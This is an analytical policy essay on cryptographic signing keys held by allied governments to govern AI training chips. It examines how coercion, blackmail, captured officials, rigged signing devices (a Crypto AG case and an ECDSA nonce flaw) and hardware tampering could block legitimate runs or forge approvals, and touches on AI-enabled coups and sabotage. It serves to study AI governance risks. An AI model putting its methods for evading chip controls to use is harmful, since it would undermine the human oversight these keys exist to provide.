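A government can use energy, as well as trade, to pressure another country. Germany bought about 55% of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. In 2022 Russia reduced the flow through its main pipeline to Germany, citing faulty turbines, and then stopped it, but Germany continued to arm Ukraine.

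### Minerals and chips in 2025 and 2026

China has recently put pressure on Japan and the Netherlands, two of MacAskill's proposed founders. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response. China demanded a retraction six days later. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces, and in February it extended the ban to 20 Japanese organisations. Chinese customs recorded no shipments of gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium to Japan in June, according to the Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*. Japan also accused Chinese fighter jets of pointing targeting radar at its aircraft, which Beijing disputed.

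Takaichi had not retracted her remarks a year later. At a summit in China on 19 November 2026, she said Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed since 1972 and declined to say whether Japan would intervene in a war. Global Times' *Takaichi claims to stick to bilateral diplomatic document with China* (2026) reported that Chinese officials still wanted a correction.

The Dutch government conceded more. In September 2025 it took effective control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, on national security grounds. In October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to halt production of some cars. China lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi at the end of that month. In November the Dutch government gave up control as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker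 Nexperia*.

The concession did not settle the dispute. China's commerce ministry called it "a first step in the right direction" in China Daily's *China welcomes Netherlands' suspension of administrative order regarding Nexperia*, and demanded that the Dutch revoke their order completely. A Dutch court still upheld the suspension of Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze more than €270 million of Nexperia's assets, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). An ally that withheld one signature to end a threat might likewise face another demand before the next run.

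Mineral controls can also affect many keyholders at once. The analyst Joris Teer said in ChinaTalk's *Rare Earths* that in April 2025 China sharply cut supplies to almost every country. Dependence on Chinese minerals therefore resembles a shared flaw, because allies that would each resist a separate threat might all run short of magnets in the same month.

Preparing for an embargo looks cheap compared with the production it could disrupt. The International Energy Agency estimates that full use of China's rare earth controls could endanger $6.5 trillion of production outside China, while a joint stockpile of 11 high-risk materials would cost about $900 million (The National's *China's rare earth export curbs may hit $6.5tn in global production* (2026)). The Business Times' *The rare-earth game* adds that an embargo works only once, because customers redesign their products and find other suppliers.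 A coercer would presumably save it for something important, which might include a decisive training run.

### When the host state is the coercer

The keys exist partly to restrain the host state, and the United States has coerced close allies before. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the US government refused to support the falling pound and obstructed Britain's access to international loans. Britain accepted a ceasefire within about a week.

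The sanctions data also include 71 cases from the early 2000s in which the United States threatened members of the International Criminal Court to get them to sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. More than 100 governments signed such treaties. But the US law that cut military aid to governments that refused did not apply to NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia or New Zealand, so the episode is weak evidence about the likely keyholders.

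More recent disputes do involve likely keyholders. In June 2026 the Netherlands was protesting against a proposed US law, the Match Act, that would further restrict its chip companies' business in China (Xu, 2026, *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs*). So the Dutch were under pressure from both Beijing and Washington over the same industry. Canada has faced US economic pressure for refusing President Trump's trade demands and is trying to sell more to other markets, according to The Business Times.

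An ally with its own AI companies would be especially vulnerable to coercion. Belfield notes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile and that a company needs each new generation to stay competitive. If the host state needed an ally's approval, it could threaten to cut off its chip supply. If the host state could also read allied communications, it would know which governments were closest to giving in.

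Under a six-of-nine rule, a host state with one key needs only five of its eight partners to sign. An ally that expects the others to sign has little reason to refuse, because refusing would bring punishment without preventing anything. Requiring unanimity removes this problem, but the last ally to hold out then faces all the pressure.

### Threats to officials and their families

In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, on a US warrant. China detained two Canadians soon afterwards: Michael Kovrig, a diplomat on leave, and Michael Spavor, a businessman. It also restricted imports of Canadian canola and meat. A Chinese spokesman suggested that releasing Meng would help resolve the two men's situation. China freed them in September 2021, only after Meng was allowed to go home.

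Canada did not release Meng early. She left after US prosecutors reached an agreement with her, so the final decision was not Canada's. In *Written Testimony* to the US Congress, Scissors asks how pressure on Canada could have worked when the United States had caused the dispute. The detentions may have influenced Washington, in which case an adversary could use one ally's citizens to pressure another ally.

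CSIS describes similar episodes, including a 2010 dispute in which China stopped four Japanese businessmen from going home until Japan had released a Chinese fishing boat captain. None of these people had access to anything like a signing key. An official who did would be a more valuable hostage. A government could reduce the risk by keeping its key custodians' names secret and forbidding them to travel to certain countries.

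Officials can be blackmailed even if they stay at home. John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow in the 1950s, had sex with men when that was a crime in Britain. Soviet agents photographed him and threatened to expose him, and he passed them naval secrets until his arrest in 1962. His government did not know about the threat, so coercing him amounted to penetrating the government. An official who could report a threat without losing his job would be harder to blackmail.

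A threat to relatives can work within hours. In December 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland held relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage and made the officials help it steal £26.5 million from the bank's Belfast headquarters. Requiring two people to act together did not prevent the theft, because the gang had threatened both. Governments could add more signers in distant places or a waiting period long enough for the police to find the hostages, but either measure would slow ordinary approvals.

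### What if people loyal to a rival win office?

A government can change its loyalties without anyone committing a crime. In Czechoslovakia, the Communists, who were close to Moscow, won 38% of the vote in a free election in 1946 and received the interior ministry in a coalition government. They used the ministry to fill the police with their supporters. Twelve ministers resigned in protest in February 1948, and the Communists took full control.

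A captured keyholder's approval would be free and deliberate, so it would not be a forged approval in the ordinary sense, and no alarm would sound. Suppose that each of nine allies holds an election every four years, and that 2% of elections bring to power a government willing to use the key for a rival. Over 20 years there would be 45 elections, and the chance of at least one such government would be

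1 − 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 60%

The 2% is invented. One captured government could block every run under unanimity, but none under six-of-nine.

The allies would also find it hard to agree that capture had happened. A new government might refuse to sign because a rival told it to, or because its voters think the training is dangerous, and voters are entitled to that view. Suspending its key in the second case would remove a check the keys are supposed to provide.

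### Why a refusal may be easier to extort than a signature

A government can withhold its signature with little consequence, give no reason beyond caution, and start signing again the following month. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an approver's veto may be desirable because it means that AI development needs the consent of all major stakeholders. Allies would therefore expect some honest refusals and might not recognise a coerced one. Approving an illegitimate run, by contrast, requires the government to sign, and the chip or the host's records may preserve that signature.

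The cases can be used to test whether this difference matters, because most targets made some concessions and refused others. The table also includes two cases from CSIS: the 2010 dispute over the fishing boat captain, and China's pressure on Mongolia after the Dalai Lama's 2016 visit.

| Target | What it gave | What it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2010 | Release of the captain without charge | An official apology |
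| Mongolia, 2016 | Regret, and a promise not to invite the Dalai Lama again | Little |
| South Korea, 2016–17 | A statement of three things it would not do | Removal of THAAD |
| Canada, 2018–21 | Little, until the US agreement with Meng | Early release of Meng |
| Australia, 2020–24 | A pause in two WTO complaints | Changes to its domestic policies |
| Lithuania, 2021–23 | Little | Reversal of its decision on the Taiwanese office |
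| Netherlands, 2025 | Suspension of the Nexperia order | Immediate revocation |
| Japan, 2025–26 | Reassurance that its Taiwan policy had not changed | A retraction |

Most of the concessions in the eight cases involved stopping an action or not taking it. Governments were less willing to apologise, retract a statement or undo a decision. Withholding a signature would be more like the concessions they made. This pattern is only rough, and sorting the cases involves judgement.

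Ukraine is a closer parallel. Russia held up Ukrainian goods at the border in August 2013 and warned of worse if Ukraine signed an association agreement with the EU. In November, a week before the planned signing, the Ukrainian government suspended its preparations and cited the need to restore trade with Russia. Russia thus obtained a refusal to sign, but the refusal was public and led to mass protests. President Yanukovych fled three months later, and his successors signed the agreement in 2014. A government that withheld its signature from a technical request to train an AI model would probably not face such protests.

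#### What publicity and allied support can change

A government that considers only its own costs will give in if

t × T > V + e × E

Here t is the probability that the coercer carries out its threat, and T is the damage if it does. V is the ally's direct loss from obeying, e is the probability that its partners or voters find out, and E is the penalty if they do.

Suppose the threatened damage T is $7.5 billion, the estimate for South Korea, and its probability t is 50%, so the expected damage is $3.75 billion. The other figures here are invented. If delaying a foreign training run costs the ally $0.1 billion and carries a 10% chance of a $5 billion penalty, obeying has an expected cost of $0.6 billion, so the ally gives in. If the ally thinks an illegitimate run would do it $50 billion of harm, the coercer would have to threaten more than $100 billion of damage, about 13 times the South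 Korean figure, to get it to sign.

Public scrutiny of refusals can help an ally resist coercion. Suppose the alliance made every member explain a refusal and had independent experts check the reasons, raising the chance of exposure to 80%. Obeying would then cost the ally $4.1 billion, and it would resist. To get the same result through compensation alone, its partners would have to cover at least 84% of the threatened loss. They could plausibly do that for a small economy. When China cut off trade with Lithuania, about $350 million a year in direct Lithuanian exports was at risk. Taiwan responded with a $1 billion credit fund and a $200 million investment fund for Lithuanian projects, according to fDi Intelligence.

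The Lithuanian dispute also helped prompt the EU to adopt an anti-coercion instrument, which lets it retaliate on behalf of a member. Such support works best if the coercer knows about it before making the threat. Punishing an ally for giving in also gives it a reason to conceal the threat, so it would be better to punish concealment and promise help to any ally that reports a threat promptly.

A coerced signature may be weak evidence against the government that gave it. The government could claim that hackers had stolen its key, and its partners might believe it after the thefts from Microsoft and others. Evidence of a signature also deters a government only if someone will be able to punish it later. If the run gave the coercer control of the most powerful AI systems, the ally might have more to fear from refusing than from signing.

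## How could one compromised ally block legitimate training?

If the chips need an ally's signature, that ally can block a training run by not signing. The other allies may be unable to tell whether its government disagrees with the run or has been infiltrated, hacked or threatened.

A rival state behind in AI has the strongest reason to want a delay. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would see a rival with far more powerful AI as a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it. They expect states to sabotage rivals' projects to build such AI before they succeed. An ally might also want time for its own AI companies to catch up, and a coercer might want a concession in an unrelated dispute. A coercer can end the block once it gets the concession, but a rival trying to catch up has reason to prolong it.

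### How expiry turns silence into a veto

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, all the approvers sign each version of the rules, which expires after a set period, such as three months, measured by a clock on the device. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the device locks down. This stops owners from avoiding new restrictions by never installing them.

If governed chips needed every approver's consent to keep running, a single silent approver could shut them all down within three months, including chips doing work nobody objected to. Aarne and Petrie recognise that an approver could use this threat to extract excessive concessions, so they let a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version.

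Suppose nine allies use this system and any five can grant an extension. The current rules allow training runs of up to 10^26 FLOP and expire on 31 March. In February the host state asks to raise the limit to 10^27 FLOP for a new model, and eight allies agree. The ninth, which an adversary controls, does not sign. On 31 March five of the other allies extend the old rules, so the chips keep running, but the new model still can't be trained. The same thing can happen at the end of June and every three months after that.

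The extension prevents a complete halt but still lets each ally veto anything new. It also preserves any flaws in the old rules, because fixing the firmware requires a new version that all nine must sign.

Choosing the fraction of approvers who must sign an extension involves a trade-off. If one signature could extend the rules, the chips would be hard to stop, but Aarne and Petrie point out that an approver could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that a newer version existed. If extension takes a majority, this trick needs several accomplices, but a group of approvers, or just two if there are only three in total, can again make demands by threatening not to sign.

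#### How much warning the allies get

The length of a halt depends on how early the allies start to renew:

length of halt = time needed to restore the signature − time left before expiry

Suppose an ally needs 30 days to replace a damaged signing device. If the allies discover the damage 14 days before expiry, the chips stop for 16 days. If they begin each renewal 45 days early, the chips don't stop. Early renewal helps much less against a deliberate refusal, because a refusal has no such repair time.

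Petrie and Aarne explain that short licences let new rules take effect sooner but burden operators. Short licences also make brief attacks more effective. An adversary that can disable an ally's signing office for only two weeks could stop chips that need a fresh licence every week, but it would probably fail against three-month licences that the allies renew early. Cutting the ally's internet connection would achieve little in either case, because licences can reach the chips by any channel, including a courier.

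### What the other allies would see

A compromised ally could block training in several ways, and the other allies would see something different in each case.

| What the ally does | When it affects the chips | What the others see |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly | When a run needs approval, or when the rules expire | A decision, with any reasons the government gives |
| Stalls | At the same points, once the deadline passes | Requests for more time or information |
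| Loses its key | At the next action that needs its signature | A report of a loss that they can't easily check |
| Raises a false safety concern | When its signature is due, or sooner if the others pause to investigate | A technical argument |
| Triggers a kill switch | Immediately | A valid command from the ally's key |

Some of these claims are easy to test. If an ally says it signed but the message went missing, it can send the signature again. If it says its key is broken, the others can offer a new one and see whether it uses it to sign. It is much harder to check whether an ally has stopped using a key it reports as lost. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can prove a signature exists by showing it, but proving that a party did not sign something would probably require hardware evidence from every device that contains the private key.

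If a government's key was used to stop the chips, that government might deny within the hour that it gave the order, and the allies could then restart the chips if the rules allowed it. But they would have to decide whether to trust the denial, which might come from an official under threat.

Finding the real cause could take longer than a licence lasts. Microsoft still could not explain the theft of its signing key after nine months, three times Aarne and Petrie's example licence lifetime. The allies would have to make several renewal decisions before they knew whether the cause was a thief, a spy or government policy.

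### When an ally can veto its own removal

Under unanimity, the other allies cannot remove the compromised ally from the list of keyholders, because that ally would have to sign the change. They also cannot lower the threshold from nine to eight, because that change needs all nine signatures too.

An accident can have the same result. If an honest ally loses the only copy of its key, nobody can sign the change that would give it a new one. The other allies could keep extending the old rules if the system allowed that. Otherwise the chips would lock down when the rules expired, and no later agreement among the nine governments could unlock them. A backup key would prevent this, but thieves could steal the backup too.

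The eight remaining allies' last option is to replace the hardware with new chips that carry only their own public keys, but this could be very expensive. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that an AI campus with one gigawatt (GW) of capacity costs about $41 billion. About two-thirds of that is computing equipment, so replacing all of it would cost about $27 billion. The allies might be able to replace only the small guarantee processors, but the processors' enclosures are meant to disable the chip if anyone tampers with them.

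The allies could avoid the trap by agreeing from the start that the other eight may remove any member, but a separate threshold for removal brings its own risks. If an adversary controlled two allies, each could refuse to remove the other. The host state could also use the rule against an honest ally by persuading or pressuring the other seven to expel it. Since the keys are supposed to restrain the host, an ally has good reason to want a veto that the others can't take away.

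### Disabling everyone else's chips

A veto is more dangerous if its holder does not need the chips it blocks. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that has secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign any update, let the permissions lapse, and continue training while everyone else's chips were locked. Even if the others could extend the old rules, it could refuse to relax them and remain the only state not bound by those rules.

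A simple model that Aarne and Petrie use for two rival blocs shows how much this could matter. The value of keeping the agreement is set at 1. U is the value of winning an AI race, d is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and w is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins. Losing is worth nothing. Breaking the agreement pays if

U × (1 − d) × w > 1

Aarne and Petrie take U = 1.5 and d = 10% as reasonable values. Breaking the agreement is then better than keeping it only if w, the state's chance of winning, is above about 74%. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning if it evades the controls while its rivals' chips keep running. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.81 and keeping it is worth 1, so the state does better to keep it. If its veto also lets it disable the rivals' chips, and this raises its chance of winning to 80%, breaking the agreement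 is worth 1.08. The 60% and 80% figures are invented, and the model exaggerates how bad losing is by treating defeat as no better than a catastrophe.

Few of the nine proposed founders could win such a race alone, so an ally is less likely than a rival bloc to attempt this for its own benefit. The allies' keys don't control the chips of a rival outside the alliance, so a rival that captures one ally's veto can stop the alliance's chips and keep using its own without having to evade any controls.

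### What a halt would cost

A halt has two kinds of cost. Expensive hardware stands idle, and a competitor gains time.

#### Idle hardware

The research institute Epoch AI models a typical 1 GW data centre owned by a large US cloud company. It puts the total cost of owning and running the site at $8.5 million per megawatt per year, or $8.5 billion for the whole gigawatt. If the site did no useful work, the owner would waste

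- **in one week:** $8.5 billion × 7/365 ≈ $163 million
- **in three months:** $8.5 billion × 3/12 ≈ $2.1 billion

These figures slightly overstate the loss, because idle chips use less electricity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the site's operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year and its up-front cost at $38 billion. Even if a halt saved all the operating expenses, it would cost about $146 million in a week and $1.9 billion in three months.

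Other estimates of the up-front cost don't change the result much. Van Nieuwerburgh's is $41 billion. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate of about $30 billion for a site near Abilene, Texas. Scaling Epoch AI's capital costs to match these estimates gives about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for three months.

An hour of idleness at Epoch AI's model site costs nearly $1 million, more than the €450,000 that Carsten L. allegedly received. A complete lockdown would idle many sites at once. Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 GW of US capacity by 2032. If all of it used governed chips and cost as much per gigawatt as Epoch AI's model site, a lockdown would waste about $30 billion a week, not counting lost income from AI services.

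The cost would be much lower if the ally blocked only one new run, because the owner could use the same chips for permitted work, such as smaller experiments or serving customers. A run that stopped halfway could resume from its last saved copy, so it would usually lose little work.

#### Lost time against a rival

How much a halt would hurt the host state's competitive position depends on how far ahead it is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe China as "only about six months behind" the United States between 2022 and 2025. If the lead were still six months, a one-week halt would use up about 4% of it and a three-month halt would use up half. This assumes the rival continues at its usual pace and the halted developers make no progress. Those developers could still prepare data and improve their methods, so a three-month halt might shorten their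 lead by less than three months.

A month's delay could also matter much more at some times than at others. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. If so, a rival would gain most by delaying the run that was about to start the recursion. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, instead expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields. In that case, no single delay would be decisive, and a rival would have to block run after run to change the outcome.

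The allies can share the cost of chips left idle by a halt, but they can't recover the lost months. Adding chips afterward might speed up the next run, if the chips and electricity were available. The host state might therefore accept the financial loss but still find the veto intolerable.

### Would a rival prefer this to sabotage?

In Hendrycks and colleagues' account of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would be discouraged from bidding for AI dominance because it would expect rivals to disable its project. Rivals would start with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage by hackers or blackmailed insiders, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that current projects are vulnerable because their sites are huge, their laboratory security is weak and their supply chains are fragile.

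Critics doubt that a state could carry out the threat. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) made an early case against it, and Mazarr has since restated the main objections. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each would also be unsure when the other had made enough progress to justify an attack, so both might act on a misreading. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. They also cite a 2018 US policy that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

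Capturing a keyholder avoids several of these difficulties. The rival needs only one ally instead of hundreds of targets, because the alliance's own chips enforce the block. Nobody has to cross a border or damage anything in the host state. Because the block looks like a decision by a friendly government, the host may have nobody to retaliate against. The rival also doesn't need to know exactly when the danger will come, since it can delay several runs by a few weeks each and stop if the allies become suspicious.

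According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat of sabotage can keep AI development slow only if security is strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough for states to observe and disrupt each other's projects. A rival state that captured a keyholder could do both, because allies would receive some description of each training run before voting on it. The captured keyholder might therefore remain useful even after the host state had secured its data centres.

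The method also has drawbacks for the rival. It works only if one ally's refusal is enough to block training, and it leaves the chips intact, so training can resume once the allies solve the problem. An agent close to a signing decision may have taken years to recruit, and an unusual refusal could draw attention to him. The rival might prefer to keep collecting secrets from him until a run seemed important enough to risk exposing him.

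A secret block is also a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it can't identify the saboteur, but a host state that believes the refusal was honest doesn't know that sabotage has taken place and will probably try again. A rival that only wanted to delay the project would have good reason to use a captured keyholder early, while open sabotage remained risky, but stopping the project permanently would require something more visible or more destructive.

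### Why a planted objection looks like a sincere one

Some vetoes are meant to block training. Aarne and Petrie see a case for letting any approver block the whole industry. They think this would be more practical if the veto covered chips used for research and development but not chips that run finished systems. A blocking group could also use its veto to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of the benefits.

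A mistaken halt is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken run. Suppose a run might cause $1 trillion of harm (an invented figure), and investigating it would leave a 1 GW site idle for three months, at a cost of $2.1 billion. If the halt would prevent the harm, it is worth the cost when the chance of harm is above about 0.2%. This calculation leaves out any progress the rival makes during the halt. The host can switch its chips back on, but it may never recover its lead, so the halt is fully reversible only if the rival doesn't use the time.

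An adversary can choose an objection that honest experts already make. Aarne and Petrie point out that the rules would have to cover technology that its own developers don't yet fully understand, so informed people can disagree about whether a run is safe. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even allies would be right to worry about an intelligence recursion. An honest ally may therefore be most likely to refuse the same run that a rival most wants to block.

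Past behaviour helps only a little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an adversary controls a particular ally. An honest ally objects to 10% of runs, and a controlled one to 50%. After one objection, the chance that the ally is controlled is

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 36%

The objection is still more likely to be honest. A second objection would raise the probability that the government is compromised to about 74%, but only if honest objections were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a government that thinks large training runs are dangerous will object to many of them. A patient adversary could also object to only 10% of runs, the same rate as an honest government, so that no one could learn anything from its objections, though this would limit how many runs it could block.

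The allies could ask the objecting government what evidence would change its mind. A government that signs once it has that evidence is probably sincere. One that keeps finding new problems deserves more suspicion, although an honest investigation can also uncover them. Even a sincere government may be raising an objection planted by a spy, if an aide like Günter Guillaume has slanted the safety advice that its minister relies on.

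The host state can't settle on its own whether an ally's refusal is honest or the work of foreign spies. It wants the training run to go ahead, so it has a motive to blame spies for an honest refusal. If it has intelligence that the ally is compromised, it may be unwilling to show the other allies how it knows. The ally may not have seen enough of the run's confidential details to defend its concern.

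Independent experts could judge an ally's objection without deciding who was behind it. This is probably the best available approach, because a planted objection can still be correct. But a 30-day review would cost about $700 million per gigawatt if the site had no other work. An adversary could force that delay before every run by finding a new plausible objection each time, even if the experts rejected them all.

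## How could compromised allies help authorise an illegitimate run?

A forged approval only unlocks chips, so it is most useful to someone who already has some. This makes the host state, where many of the chips are, a more dangerous attacker than a foreign power. Blocking is different because a rival can benefit from it without access to any chips.

### Who would want to forge an approval?

A foreign adversary would need six approvals under a six-of-nine rule, and governed chips to use them on. Smuggled chips are the more plausible target, since six forged approvals would unlock them. The adversary could also hack into a data centre in the host state, but the owner would probably notice that thousands of expensive chips were busy with somebody else's work. An adversary might also forge approvals to help a faction in the host state that it hoped to influence.

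The keys exist mainly to guard against a faction inside the host state. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect advanced AI to help people seize power by designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading the public and hacking. Rivals with the same systems could keep each other in check, so a faction would want exclusive access. It could also use AI workers to replace staff who might refuse an order or alert the press. It might not need much force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

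The argument depends on AI outperforming the best human experts in these fields, which was well beyond the systems of 2025. With such AI, the early steps toward a coup might look ordinary. Davidson and colleagues expect heads of state to demand special access on national security grounds, and company executives to cite productivity or legal liability. Allies have their own reason to worry, because a coup in the country that leads in AI could let the plotters dominate other countries too.

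An ally's custodians, the officials who look after its signing device, could also be disloyal and approve a run without telling their government. Custodians in one country can supply only one approval, so they are mainly a danger when they help someone else. But custodians from several allies might train together and know each other well, and a few could agree to approve a run they believed was good for the alliance.

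### The host state starts one approval ahead

In the earlier nine-state calculation, every keyholder was a possible victim. If the attacker is the host government, or a faction that controls the host's key, one approval is certain. Under a six-of-nine rule, the attacker needs approvals from only five of the host's eight allies.

Let the host be one of the five states with a 2% chance of compromise. The other eight are four states at 2%, three at 10% and one at 30%. If the host controls the weakest ally, it needs at least four of the remaining seven, and the chance of getting them is about 148 in a million. If it doesn't, it needs at least five of the seven, and the chance is about 3.2 in a million. Overall, the chance in a million is

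0.3 × 148 + 0.7 × 3.2 ≈ 47

This is about 5 in 100,000, or 25 times the 1.9 in a million for an outside attacker. The table gives the same comparison for other rules.

| Rule | Forging by an outsider | Forging by the host |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine | 54% | 100% |
| Five of nine | 0.007% | 0.12% |
| Six of nine | 2 in a million | 5 in 100,000 |
| Seven of nine | 3 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
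| All nine | 1 in 10¹² | 5 in 10¹¹ |

Even these figures apply only if the host is no better than an outsider at compromising its allies. But allied governments exchange intelligence, buy each other's equipment and post officers to each other's headquarters. If these links doubled the host's chance of compromising each ally, its chance of forging an approval under six-of-nine would rise to about 0.13%. The figures also exclude open pressure, which could win approvals from governments whose systems were perfectly secure.

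The host might not need to forge anything, because under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. The draft treaty lists major decisions that need more support, including choosing the company that develops the AI, setting limits on the AI's goals, deploying a model and releasing its weights. Starting a training run is not on the list. Unless the founders interpreted the list broadly, the United States could approve any run with its own votes, and the allies would have to rely on the kill switches and the encrypted weights.

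### Could the host bypass its own chips?

The host state's engineers can physically reach the chips on its territory. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie list several ways a state could escape the controls without an ally's key: compromising the factory, diverting chips to a secret data centre, tampering with chips in a known one, or stockpiling chips that never had the controls. MacAskill's plan would limit the damage by placing half of the project's compute outside the United States, but the other half could still be enough for a very large run.

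The number of chips that the host must alter depends on its aim. Aarne and Petrie point out that forbidden training takes a large number of compromised chips, whereas extracting a finished model may take only one. They propose that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices. If the inspectors test a fraction p and the batch contains n compromised devices, the chance that they test at least one of these is

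1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors test one device in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device when 1,000 are compromised, and they are almost certain to when 10,000 are. If only one is compromised, the chance is 0.1%. Factory sampling therefore protects better against an illegitimate training run than against model theft. It doesn't protect against changes the host makes after delivery, when security depends entirely on the tamper-resistant enclosure.

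A faction has fewer resources than a whole state. A dozen plotters might struggle to open 100,000 enclosures unnoticed, and could find it easier to use a few compromised allies. The keys are therefore likely to restrain a small conspiracy better than they would restrain a united host government.

### Crypto AG: when the host is already inside

Intelligence agencies in the likely host state have secretly controlled their allies' security equipment before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and the BND secretly owned it in equal shares from June 1970, and the CIA owned it alone from June 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*.

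*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on internal CIA and BND histories of the Crypto AG operation. The company sold secure models to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. The Americans' targets included the NATO members Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, so "friendly" had a narrow meaning. None of those four is among MacAskill's nine founders, but South Korea is, and it was one of the company's eight largest customers in 1981. Gizmodo lists South Korea and Japan among at least 62 countries that reportedly used the devices and had their messages intercepted.

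#### What a rigged signing device could do

In the mid-1960s an analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA) realised that an electronic machine could seem to produce endless random characters while repeating itself often enough for the agency to find the pattern. The NSA then designed the inner workings of a model that Crypto AG released in 1967. Later designs had to pass the usual statistical tests, and the weakness had to look like an error to anyone who found it.

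Crypto AG's machines let the agencies read messages but not sign them. The same kind of weakness in a signing device would be worse. In ECDSA, a widely used signature system, the device picks a new secret random number u for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s × u = h + r × d

Here h comes from the hash of the message, d is the private key, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Anyone who has the message and the signature knows h, r and s. Someone who can also predict u can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

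d = (s × u − h) ÷ r

One genuine signature would thus give the device's designer a working copy of the ally's key. The device would still produce valid signatures, so the ally might not notice. Engineers can avoid this particular flaw by having the device compute u from the message and the key with a published method, but the ally would have to check that its device did so.

#### Why the customers did not find out

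Some of Crypto AG's engineers noticed that its algorithms were weak. Two concluded that they could break one model's code by comparing only 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Management discouraged questions about the algorithms. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had apparently repaired Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages.

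Customers knew even less. Argentina became suspicious of its machines during the Falklands War in 1982. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician secretly working for the CIA and the BND. He assured the Argentines that their main system was unbreakable, and they kept buying. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected its links to the West. An ally that trusts the host enough to buy its signing devices would have less reason to be suspicious.

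Widman told American officials that he saw himself as part of a critical struggle for Western intelligence. Most of the executives who knew the secret also acted out of conviction and, unlike Widman, took no extra pay, according to the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's article, *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Background checks that look for debts and enemy contacts would miss an allied custodian with similar motives.

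Germany's experience shows that helping the host offers an ally little protection from its spying. The BND agreed to sell its share of Crypto AG in 1993, partly because it objected to American spying on allies, and soon lost access to the intelligence. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that US agencies had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, as the Daily Herald reprint notes. The host could use such a tap to learn how a chancellor meant to decide, though not to produce a signature.

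A country's own intelligence service may know about a weakness and keep it secret. A Swiss parliamentary committee found that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who was behind Crypto AG. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), the service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign communications and did not tell the responsible minister. The Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019, SecurityWeek reported. An allied service that could read other governments' messages through a flaw in their signing devices would also have a reason not to report the flaw.

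People who were proud of the operation wrote the CIA and BND histories, which may therefore exaggerate its success. German and US officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic. The operation served ordinary government policy rather than a plot to seize power, but a faction that gained control of the intelligence agencies would gain whatever access to allied systems the agencies already had.

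### What could one weak ally contribute?

If the host is certain to control the weakest ally, the host's chance of forging an approval under a six-of-nine rule rises from about 47 to 148 in a million. The ally's influence over other governments could help the host more than this increase does.

A host could lie about a run without stealing any keys. Suppose each of the eight allies reviews the request separately and has a 20% chance of being fooled (an invented percentage, like the others in this example). The host needs to fool at least five allies, and has about a 1% chance of doing so. If one ally is compromised and always approves, the host needs to fool at least four of the other seven, and its chance rises to about 3.3%.

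Suppose the compromised ally also announces that its inspectors have visited the data centre and found nothing wrong. If this raises every other ally's chance of being fooled from 20% to 40%, the host's chance of success rises to 29%. Most of the increase comes from the false report rather than the extra signature. A host might therefore gain more from corrupting one respected inspectorate than from stealing the key of an ally that the others ignore.

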